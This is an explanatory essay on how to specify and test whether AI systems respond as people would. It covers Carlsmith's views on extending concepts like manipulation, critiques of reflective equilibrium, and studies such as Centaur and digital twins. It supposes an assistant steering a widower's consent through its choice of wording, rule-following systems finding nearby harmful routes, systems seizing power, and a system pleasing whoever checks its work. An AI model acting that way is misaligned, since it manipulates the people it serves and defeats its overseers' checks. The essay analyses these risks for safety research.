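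Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't easily tell when they have succeeded. They can grade a system's forecasts when the events occur, and test arguments about product safety on products where a mistake does little harm. But no later event shows whether it was acceptable to use the pigs. People may come to agree about it and still be mistaken. Carlsmith also thinks that intelligent aliens would probably develop methods much like ours for judging whether a technology is safe, which gives a machine some chance of picking them up in other work. He is less confident that aliens would share our ethics.

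He suggests training systems on good examples of philosophical reasoning, especially by people who have to apply a principle to a real and unfamiliar decision. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and see what they conclude. None of this requires settling every philosophical question in advance. People get many such questions wrong and still manage, and an AI system that is unsure whether a hot dog is a sandwich can ask somebody or get it wrong without much harm.

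### When the question decides the answer

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems have to extend well. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated people. Everyone can recognize brainwashing as manipulation, but it is often unclear whether an emotional speech is manipulative, and philosophers have not developed the concept very far. An advanced system will be able to predict and control people's reactions much better than any parent, teacher or advertiser can, so nearly everything it says to them may raise a question about manipulation that human practice does little to answer.

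Asking people won't always help. The case may be too complicated to explain, as when a system has to judge a strange form of contact with a million bots. There may be no time to ask, or the way the system phrases the question may determine the reply.

Suppose the assistant in the widower's home finds that he takes his pills more reliably if it first asks about his late wife. Its instructions forbid manipulation, so it has to decide whether this counts. It could put the question to him in either of two ways:

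- "You seem to remember your pills more easily after we've talked about her. Shall we keep doing that?"
- "I bring her up because it makes you more likely to do what I ask. Do you mind?"

Both descriptions are true. The assistant knows the widower well enough to predict that he will happily agree if it uses the friendly wording and object if it uses the blunt one. So P(objects | s, the widower, friendly wording) is close to 0 and P(objects | s, the widower, blunt wording) is close to 1. By choosing the wording, the assistant sets C and therefore his answer.

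The gamblers who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other also gave answers that depended on the question. But a researcher who cannot predict which wording will produce which answer has little power to steer people, and this assistant can predict it. If it gives him both descriptions, their order may determine his answer. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, it no longer controls the answer, but the answer still depends on the toss. To recognize a neutral wording, it would need to know which kinds of influence are fair, which is what it was trying to find out.

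The assistant could also tell him about both wordings and how it expects him to answer each. This is surely more respectful than choosing the favorable wording and not mentioning the other, and most people would probably approve of it on reflection. But the difficulty remains, because the assistant can also predict his reply to this explanation. Carlsmith concludes that to meet even a fairly modest standard of safety, a very capable system must extend the concept of manipulation in ways people would endorse, including to cases they cannot understand. He expects similar problems with honesty.

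### Reflection with more than one ending

The argument assumes that people would endorse something definite on reflection. Carlsmith himself had earlier raised doubts about this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He found the view attractive but could not find a satisfactory way to say which idealized version counts.

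One of his examples is a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If proper reflection includes reading it, she ends up an egoist. If it doesn't, someone has to explain why a reflective person should avoid a book with no mistakes in it. The order of experiences may also matter, because a person who reads the novel first may interpret everything she learns later in light of it.

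Carlsmith doubts that giving her all the relevant information, so that order no longer matters, would be enough. Someone who knew every fact would still have to decide how much weight to give a principle that conflicts with a strong intuition. She would also be very unlike her present self. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light flowing through tiny machines and cannot explain to the present Carlsmith why they are wonderful. The present Carlsmith could create a field of happy puppies instead, and he sees no clear way to tell whether this being has understood something precious or has gone wrong.

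Letting each person choose the method of reflection may not settle which method is right, because people's present views about how to reflect may be confused or contradictory. Treating those views as final would make it impossible to be wrong about them. If a person should instead choose the method she would favor after reflecting, she already needs a method to find out which one that is. People's approval of a method after using it isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing would also produce approval.

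In terms of P(r | s, H, C), there may be a separate fact for each fully specified way of reflecting, but no further fact that makes one of them the right C. Some answers would hardly depend on which C is used. Carlsmith thinks that few plausible versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, and a designer could safely rely on agreement of that kind. Where the versions disagree, he suspects that people partly create their values by choosing. If so, predicting a person's reflective verdict cannot replace that person's choice.

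### Objections to the method itself

Critics of reflective equilibrium have made several of the same points. Rawls conceded that one person might reach different equilibria depending on her starting judgments or how her reflection went, as Nora could. Some critics conclude that the method gives arbitrary results, but its defenders reply that it can make a belief better justified without leading everyone to the same belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon recommends that people who disagree compare their reasoning, look for the step where they diverged, and ask who made the better decision there. If both decisions still seem sound, he accepts that both views may be equally justified. Two philosophers can reasonably accept that outcome, but someone designing a single AI system would still have two standards for it.

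The starting judgments may also be bad. Someone who sincerely believes that random killing is a duty could adjust her other beliefs to fit and end up with a consistent set of horrible beliefs. Defenders of the method answer that she would have to consider all the arguments against her view, and that no method, including the scientific one, can guarantee good results for someone who will not give up an absurd belief. Excluding such beliefs from the start would require someone to decide which judgments are unreasonable. A designer might be glad to do that for random killing, but the method would then depend on the designer's judgment.

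Experiments also suggest that reflection does not remove some irrelevant influences. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither expertise nor a request to reflect reduced the effect. Peter Singer argues that some moral intuitions are relics of evolution. Many people think it worse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills someone else. Singer attributes this to emotions that evolved when people could only kill at close quarters, and he sees no reason why the method of killing should matter morally.

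Defenders say that people can take all this into account as they reflect, for example by learning about order effects and correcting for them, or by reading Singer and giving less weight to their judgment about the footbridge case. But a method that can accommodate every criticism specifies very little, and some critics call it nearly empty. Scanlon accepts part of the charge, but answers that the method does rule out treating any class of judgments as beyond question, or excluding one, before the process starts. That may be enough for a philosophical method, but a designer who wants to use it as C needs much more detail, such as which arguments people hear, in what order, and when they stop.

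### Whose philosophy?

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, argues that much human philosophy must be wrong because people disagree so much, even within a single tradition and far more across traditions. A designer could build one tradition into AI systems, which would impose it on everyone else without their consent. Or the systems could somehow copy the whole range of human philosophies, or some compromise between them, along with their mistakes. Dai finds none of these options acceptable.

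Dai also doubts that people will be able to tell whether a machine does philosophy well. An earlier post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares the problem with AI-generated pictures of hands, which used to have too many fingers. Anyone can spot a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and developers can take more photographs of them. These advantages have since made much better AI pictures of hands possible, as the analogy would suggest. Philosophy still lacks them, because good examples are scarce and slow to produce, and nobody has a good explicit account of what makes them good. In the comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai adds that a very capable system might learn to produce whatever impresses human judges. If AI systems surpass people in most fields but remain poor at philosophy, it may be too late to stop and fix them.

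The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, giving about 60% odds in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The post describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask the best performers about ethics. If systems with very different methods agreed, this would be some evidence that they had found the truth.

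If this worked, designers would not need a specifically human standard for those questions. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that careful reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. Agreement between systems would also be weaker evidence if they had all learned their intuitions from the same human writing.

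In his essay, Carlsmith says that the question of whose philosophy to follow has the same structure as "aligned to whom?", which arises for any attempt to make AI systems do what people want. People differ in how they would extend their values as well as in the values themselves. He takes no strong position on whom to choose, except that the standard should be a human or a set of humans. The work of giving the system the right capability and disposition is much the same whoever is chosen.

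This is a fair reply to the objection that disagreement makes the project meaningless, but it does not make Dai's options more attractive, because someone still has to choose among them. It also doesn't help when one person's own views conflict. If the designer names Nora as the standard, the system still has to know whether she would keep her judgment about the charity or her stricter principle.

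### How exact the match must be

An indefinite standard causes less trouble if a system only has to come close to it. In his November 2025 essay on alien motives, Carlsmith argues that coming close is often enough, because a system can be safe, just as an image classifier can be useful, if it behaves well on the inputs it actually receives.

How close the match has to be depends on what the system is for. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI system that people would trust to remake the future according to its own values, without accepting further correction. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that such a system's values would have to be almost exactly right. The reasoning is that it would search all possible futures for the one it rated highest, and a small error in its values could make that future worthless to people. He does not think anyone should be trying to build a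 sovereign. He also suspects that people who discuss sovereigns assume too readily that a person's values on reflection exist and have a definite content.

He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely. Such a system checks whether each possible action complies with its instructions and rejects any that don't. It may still pursue a distant goal, such as making money over ten years, but only because someone has told it to and only by permitted means. It does not try to maximize future obedience, so if it must not lie, it does not lie now, even if this will lead it to tell five lies later.

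Carlsmith compares two tasks to explain why this leaves more room for error. Recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph requires only a rough idea of what cats look like. Producing the most catlike image possible requires a more accurate idea, because the search for that image will find and exaggerate any flaw in it. Following an instruction is more like recognizing cats. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty that led to the same behavior in training as honesty would have. The system might still be honest in every case that matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy.

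The harm from a small mismatch between schmonesty and honesty depends on how strongly the system selects for things that dishonesty helps achieve, such as profit. Suppose, for illustration, that a system considers 1,000 plans for raising money, and people would call 300 of them dishonest. Schmonesty rules out 295 of those and no others, which leaves 705 plans, five of them dishonest. If the system picks one of the 705 for reasons unrelated to honesty, the chance that it picks a dishonest plan is 5 in 705, or about 0.7%. But lies are often profitable. If the five dishonest plans are also the most lucrative ones left, a system that picks the most lucrative plan will choose a dishonest one.

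Carlsmith recognizes this problem, which AI researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor." When a rule blocks one harmful route to a goal, a system that pursues the goal hard enough finds a similar route that the rule does not cover. He points out that the problem would also affect a system with perfectly human concepts, because human rules have gaps too. His argument therefore depends partly on limiting what a system can do, as well as its goals. It also depends on what happens when the system's concepts diverge from human ones, since strange behavior is much less serious if it makes the system temporarily useless than if it leads the system to seize power.

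He thinks that if more advanced systems followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of late 2025 did, people could get a lot of useful work from them, including research on making later systems safe. Still, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on very powerful systems with strange motives, and wants people to try hard to avoid having to.

### Where a rough match is not enough

A system does not need subtle reasoning to see that it should not kill people, copy itself onto outside computers without permission or lie about its motives, and a slightly inhuman concept of harm would rule these out just as well as a human one would. Carlsmith's January 2026 essay makes an exception for some of the cases that need philosophy most, such as whether a particular way of talking to someone is manipulative. The answer can depend on small details of the concept, so the system's starting concept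 and its way of extending it both have to be closer to ours. When the system gets such a case wrong, it may be impossible to tell which of the two is at fault, just as it can be unclear whether two philosophers started with different concepts or reasoned differently from the same one.

Carlsmith includes some large political decisions here, such as how to govern the settlement of space, because a wrong answer might become permanent. He suggests leaving these decisions until later and first building systems that do not go rogue, for use in work that does not require a very close match. Those systems could then help build others that meet the higher standard, or help find ways to keep humans at the center of the decisions.

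He doubts that people can postpone the problem of manipulation in this way, because the systems that help with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. A system that helped them define manipulation would have to explain the possible definitions, and its wording could influence which one they accepted.

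## Whether a match with human generalization can be checked

A designer who has chosen a reference group (H) and conditions (C) still has to find out whether a system responds as those people would. The possible tests depend on whether anyone can put people in the same situation.

Researchers can already check whether a system's generalization matches that of humans in many new situations. For example, they could offer steak grown from cells, which didn't exist in 1950, to a hundred vegetarians, count how many eat it and compare the count with the system's prediction. For situations still to come, such as a world in which nobody dies of old age, researchers can record a system's predictions and wait to see how people respond. But people could never understand some situations, such as a dispute among a million software agents whose messages would take a thousand years to read. Nobody can give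 an informed response to that dispute, so evidence about how a system handles it has to come from other situations or from inside the system.

### Games nobody had played

A test of generalization is most convincing when its situations did not exist at the time researchers built the system. Manning and Horton (2026) created hundreds of thousands of such situations in *General Social Agents*. They started from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. In an earlier study of 108 students, 62% asked for 17 or 18. The language model GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

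Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions for the model, most of which stated how many steps ahead a player thinks, and found the mixture that best fit the students' requests. For comparison, they did the same with instructions unrelated to strategy, such as always asking for one particular number. A mixture of these number instructions reproduced the students' requests exactly, but on two variants of the game with different payoffs, it predicted people's choices less accurately than the model did with no instructions. The mixture based on strategic thinking predicted those choices much better.

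For the main test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 with different ranges, bonuses and rules. They registered the model's answers before 4,500 people played, about three per game. On average, the strategic mixture gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as the uninstructed model did. The factor was 1.38 against Nash equilibrium, which assumes fully rational players, and 1.48 against a leading psychological model of strategic thinking. It was only 1.22 against a forecast that treats every option as equally likely. That forecast uses no knowledge of people, yet it beat the uninstructed model and both theories, which suggests that people's first moves in an unfamiliar game are hard to predict.

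Because the 1,500 games were drawn at random, the result holds, within a known margin of error, for the hundreds of thousands of games in the set that nobody has played. It does not extend to games outside the set. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations of people in games with new rules. One language model turned records of people's behavior into profiles, which scored features taken from the research literature, and a second model used the profiles to simulate people in the new games. The games came from three families, in which players contributed to a shared fund, bargained in groups of three or requested money as above. When the profiles came from the same family as the new game, a single well-chosen feature brought the simulated responses closer to the human distribution, and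 adding more features gave no clear further benefit. Profiles from a different family gave uneven gains, and some made the predictions worse than using no profile.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to cover a much wider range of behavior with one model. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains transcripts from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

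Binz and colleagues tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people it had not seen in training and then on experiments it had not seen. One experiment kept a familiar task but changed the story, so that people looked for treasure by magic carpet instead of by spaceship. Another changed the structure, by adding a third option to a game in which people choose between two options with unknown rewards. A third used logic problems, which they had deliberately kept out of the training data. The table converts the scores from these tests into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the response a person actually made.

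| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain (logic) | 19% | 15% | none available |

The rows cannot be compared with each other because the tasks allow different numbers of responses, but Centaur led in every row. It also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Some of these tests differ only slightly from the training data. For example, the training data had no game with exactly three options, but it did have games with more than three.

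Other researchers soon questioned what the scores meant. In these tests, Centaur predicted only a person's next choice, given everything the person had done so far. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a very poor model of a person can do this well. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two options, and the first pays off more often until halfway through, when the second becomes the better one. The person picks the first option 55 times, notices the change and picks the second 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the same rule made the choices itself, it would keep picking the first option and never switch as the person did.

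Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, so that each choice built on its own earlier ones. In the game with the swap, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training came closer to the expected pattern, although that pattern came from a simple mathematical learner, not people. In a second game, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration in the same game using a different measure, so this point is disputed. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. Testing a model on its own sequence of choices is more relevant to a designer, because an AI system that acts in the world also has to build on its own earlier actions.

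Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted J throughout and so failed to match people. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did on all four tasks. When everything except the sequence of choices was removed, it still outperformed them on two. Much of its success must therefore come from regularities in the sequences, such as how often people repeat a choice. Centaur makes some use of the original instructions, since it predicted significantly better with them. But a model can evidently score well on a new task by relying on patterns that are not new.

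Training a language model to be an assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a successor to Psych-101 with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They used it to compare "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants that developers made from them. The base model predicted people better in almost every pair. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the average gap was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training doesn't always have this effect, since Centaur also had further training and improved on its base model by 0.28 on tasks that were not in its training data. The loss comes from what developers train assistants to give, which is usually the correct answer rather than the one a person would give.

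All of these studies ask a model what people would do. They don't test whether the model would act the same way, and a version of Carlsmith's worry is that it may not. To learn whether Q(r | s) matches P(r | s, H, C), a researcher has to put the system itself in the situation and see how it responds.

### Predictions about individuals

If the standard is one named person, such as Ruth the retired nurse, a system has to predict her answers. Companies already sell "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about a real person so they can answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and asked the twins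 the questions from those studies.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. This sounds respectable until one sees what else scored nearly as well:

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with the full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Model told only age, income and other demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
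| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The two columns measure different things. Suppose two people rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics answers 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. Their twins answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off but in the right order. Getting the order right raises the correlation but not the accuracy. By either measure, the 500 answers helped only a little. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

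People tend to keep whichever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the underlying model's training data described the classic one. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. Later studies support their main point. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models with a low average error often just give answers close to what is typical of everyone, and the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's personal details to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions of that participant's choices.

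Training a model specifically to predict human behaviour improves its predictions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experimental results. Chiron predicted individuals' answers correctly 50% of the time across 29 areas, compared with 39 to 42% for leading general models. Its advantage was much larger on 15 experiments it had not seen, where its average error in effect size was 0.22, compared with at least 1.25 for the general models. Psychologists often calculate effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers. If people's averages differ by half a point and their answers have a spread of one point, the effect size is 0.5. If a model gets the averages right but its answers have a spread of only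 0.2, the effect size comes out at 2.5. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron to reproduce the spread as well as the averages.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1 with human data, because people unpredictably misread questions, click the wrong number or answer in a bad mood. The best score any predictor can reach despite this noise is called the noise ceiling.

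Researchers usually estimate the reliability of human ratings by comparing people with each other. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), 25 people rated how authentic each of 137 images looked. The researchers split the raters at random into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the two groups' average ratings, and repeated this 20 times. After correcting for the small size of the groups, they obtained the reliability of the average rating, which is the share of its variation across images that isn't noise.

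Suppose the reliability is 0.64. If the variance of the observed averages is 100, then 64 of it comes from real differences between the images and 36 from noise. A perfect predictor gives the real value for each image. Its predictions have a standard deviation of 8, the square root of 64, and the observed averages have one of 10. The two share a covariance of 64, because the noise is unrelated to the real values. The correlation is therefore

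64 / (8 × 10) = 0.8

which is the square root of the reliability. No predictor can be expected to correlate above 0.8 with these data, and one that reaches 0.72 has come 90% of the way.

A second group of raters of the same size would correlate with the first at only 0.64, because both groups' ratings are noisy. A system can therefore agree with people better than other people do and still fall short of perfect. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) separates these standards by calculating one ceiling for a typical person and a higher one for an ideal predictor. The ceiling also depends on the number of raters. Doubling it would raise the reliability from 0.64 to 0.78 and the ceiling from 0.8 to 0.88, even with the same images and the same kind of raters.

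Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers, so that 100% means the model does as well as the person. This ratio can make a model look better than it is unless it is compared with the ratio for random answers. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study of twins with an accuracy of 72% and a ratio of 88%, which implies that people repeated their own answers with an accuracy of about 82%. If people were equally consistent in Peng and colleagues' own study, random answers would have had a ratio of 77%.

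A more serious difficulty is that a noise ceiling can count lasting differences between people as noise. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used brain recordings in which nobody saw the same item twice, so the researchers could not measure how much one person varies and had to estimate the ceiling from differences between people. That is reasonable for a model of the average, but P(r | s, H, C) includes lasting differences between people. In the V-shaped learning task, such a ceiling would treat the difference between people who continue the V and people who stay near the trained values as noise, although a designer would want to know about that difference most.

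### What agreement cannot show

A simpler score is agreement, which is how often a system gives the same response as a randomly chosen person. Suppose people split evenly between responses A and B. A system that always gives A agrees with a random person half the time. So do a coin-flipping system and another human. If a system gives A with probability q, it agrees with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for any q.

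When people's answers split unevenly, measuring agreement favors a system that always gives the most common answer over one that matches the human distribution. Of the townspeople who saw the hair fork for two seconds, 70% said "fork", 20% said "hairpin" and 10% did not know. A system trained to maximize agreement would always say "fork", and would agree with a random townsperson 70% of the time. A system that matched the town's distribution exactly would agree only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which is also how often two random townspeople agree with each other.

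Comparing whole distributions solves this problem. In the even split, the system that always picks A has Q(A) = 1 where people have P(A) = 0.5, while the coin matches people's 0.5. The probability scores in the studies of games and of Centaur have the same advantage, because they heavily penalize a system for assigning zero probability to something people do. Manning and Horton had to blend 20% random play into most of their forecasts because a single choice that a forecast had ruled out would have made its score infinitely bad.

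A coin that matches an even split between answers A and B may still be unlike the people who gave those answers. Half of them might always say A and half always say B, or each person might be undecided and equally likely to say either. If a researcher could ask everyone twice and they had no memory of the first time, people with fixed answers would always repeat themselves, while undecided people would do so half the time. But people may remember their first answer or have thought about the situation since, so the second time would no longer test how they respond to a new situation. Asking more people once doesn't help either, because the expected split is even in both cases.

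The difference matters to a designer because a system that chooses at random behaves like an individual person only if people are undecided. If they are firmly divided, each person would choose consistently, unlike the assistant that drew a new response for each widower.

Researchers can partly get around this by giving the same people several different new situations. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 Americans complete tasks such as gambling, learning categories and dividing money, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. When the two tasks were of different kinds, the model gave people's actual choices 4 to 9% more probability than the original Centaur did, and this advantage depended on having the record of the person being predicted. Some of the spread in choices therefore comes from differences between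 people. The result does not show how much of the split in any one situation comes from those differences, because a person may be consistent in gambling and undecided about dividing money. To treat two situations as repeats of each other, a researcher also has to judge that they are alike in the ways that matter, and people may not generalize from one to the other as the researcher does.

### Predictions made in advance

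A researcher can record a system's predictions of how people will respond to situations they haven't yet met, and keep them sealed until people have responded. This prevents anyone from adjusting the predictions to fit the responses, or from inventing an explanation afterwards, as critics accuse evolutionary psychologists of doing. It also guarantees that the system did not learn the answer from its training data. Manning and Horton did this on a small scale when they registered the model's answers before anyone played.

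Researchers can avoid waiting for new results by using models whose training data ended before existing results came out. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked how large the effects would be. The models could not search the web. The most recent, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers published since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, while predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of them did. The ranges were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

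These forecasts are good, but they concern average effects, and an average can be right when the predicted distribution is wrong. The trials also resemble many earlier ones. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when the description of the trial was longer, which fits the idea that people's responses depend on details of s and C. Nobody can yet supply such details about a world without death from old age. A researcher could store the system unchanged and ask for its predictions once such a world exists but before people have responded to it. By then, people will have lived through years of events that the system has no information about. Describing those events to the system would narrow this gap, but someone would have to choose what to include, and the choice could affect the predictions.

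### When AI advice changes the human response

Unlike a sealed prediction, an AI system that millions of people consult can influence the people it is compared with, which may make it look more humanlike than it is.

Experiments have found such influence on both opinions and writing. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favored one side. Their posts and the opinions they reported afterwards both shifted toward that side. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that readers found stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but that these stories were more similar to each other than stories by writers who worked alone. In P(r | s, H, C), an effect like the one on opinions moves shares from one response to another, while an effect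 like the one on stories concentrates them on fewer responses.

The effect on a test is easy to calculate. Let P be the share of people who would accept some new treatment without AI advice, Q the rate at which a system favors accepting it, and a the share of people who adopt the system's answer instead of forming their own. The share that a researcher then observes is

(1 − a)P + aQ

and the gap between the system and the observed share is (1 − a)(Q − P). Suppose 30% of people would accept the treatment unaided, the system favors it 90% of the time, and half of the people follow the system. The researcher observes that 60% accept. The system now seems to be off by 30 percentage points instead of 60, although it has not changed and neither has anyone's unaided judgment. If everyone followed its advice, the match would be perfect. The error can also grow, if people distrust the system and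 do the opposite of what it recommends.

As long as some people have not had AI advice, a researcher can compare them with people who have. "Without AI advice" and "with AI advice" are then two settings of C, each with its own response distribution, and the designer can specify which distribution the system should match. The comparison becomes harder as AI tools spread. Someone who never asks a system about the treatment may have friends who did, may have read articles that a system helped to write, and may have learned to argue from essays that a system corrected. Eventually there may be no group left that shows how people would respond without AI influence.

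The unaided response may not be the better standard. People with good advice know more, so a designer who wants the response that people would approve on reflection has reason to let them have that advice. But then the system helps to set the standard by which people judge it, just as the widower's assistant could determine his verdict on manipulation by choosing how to word the question. Sealed predictions would at least show how far people have moved. If a system from 2026 predicted that 30% would accept the treatment and 60% do, either the prediction was wrong or something has changed people since, and the researcher knows to investigate.

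### Situations nobody can understand

When people cannot understand a situation, neither an experiment nor a sealed prediction helps. The most direct evidence is then the system's performance on situations that people can judge.

This evidence covers only cases that people can judge. If a system passes the test in all 1,500 cases drawn at random from a large set, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would fail in less than about 0.2% of the whole set. The calculation assumes that every case had some chance of being drawn. Cases that no human can judge had no chance, so the figure does not apply to them. Manning and Horton similarly note that their method gives guarantees only within a set of situations that researchers define beforehand. Two systems could give identical responses in every case that people can check and opposite responses in all other cases, just as "plus" and "quus"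 agree on every sum that a person has worked out.

Success on checkable cases is still evidence about the cases that can't be checked. If a system matches people across many very different situations, it probably extends experience much as they do, and it would be a strange coincidence if that changed suddenly at exactly the point where human understanding ends. But the strength of this argument depends on how varied the tests are. The profiles that Na and colleagues built worked well on new games of the same family and unreliably on other families, and the second result could not have been predicted from the first. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that even Centaur's 160 experiments amount to a single task, completing a story about someone in an experiment. If so, a designer should hesitate to count them as 160 separate successes.

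Researchers can also simulate the problem using novices and experts. They could train a system only on cases that novices can judge, let it respond to cases that only experts can judge, and compare its responses with the experts' judgments. A good match would show that a system can extend a human way of responding to cases that the people who taught it cannot understand. If the match became worse as the cases became harder, that would be a clear warning. The simulation differs from the real problem because the experts are human too, and learned what they know in ways that the novices could have followed.

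Looking inside a system could provide evidence that no number of correct responses can. If researchers find that a network recognizes huskies by the snow around them, they can predict that it will fail on grass before anyone tests it there. They have some reason to trust it on grass if they find that it relies on the dog's shape. Similarly, knowing which features of a situation a system responds to could help researchers predict its behavior in cases that nobody can judge.

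Early attempts at this give mixed results for Centaur. Binz and colleagues used its internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the magic carpet task or an abstract version of it. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examined the same kind of task, in which some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was last rewarded, and others do a bit of both. Centaur reproduces this mixture quite closely, but the paper finds no explicit mechanism in it for evaluating a first move by where it is likely to lead, which is what the standard theory says planners do. On this account, Centaur produces humanlike output by a different process from the one people use, which is a reason to expect it to differ from them in situations unlike the tests.

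This kind of inspection also has limits. Asano and colleagues could read a person's behavioral tendencies from their model's internal activity, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its responses. To show that the information has an effect, researchers have to change it and see whether the responses change too. A system may also use one method in familiar situations and another in strange ones, so researchers would have to inspect it in a strange one. When a situation is beyond human understanding, there is no human reasoning to compare with the system's. At best, researchers could establish that the system was still using a method that people had examined and approved in simpler cases, and that nothing else, such as a tendency to please whoever checks its work, was affecting the result.
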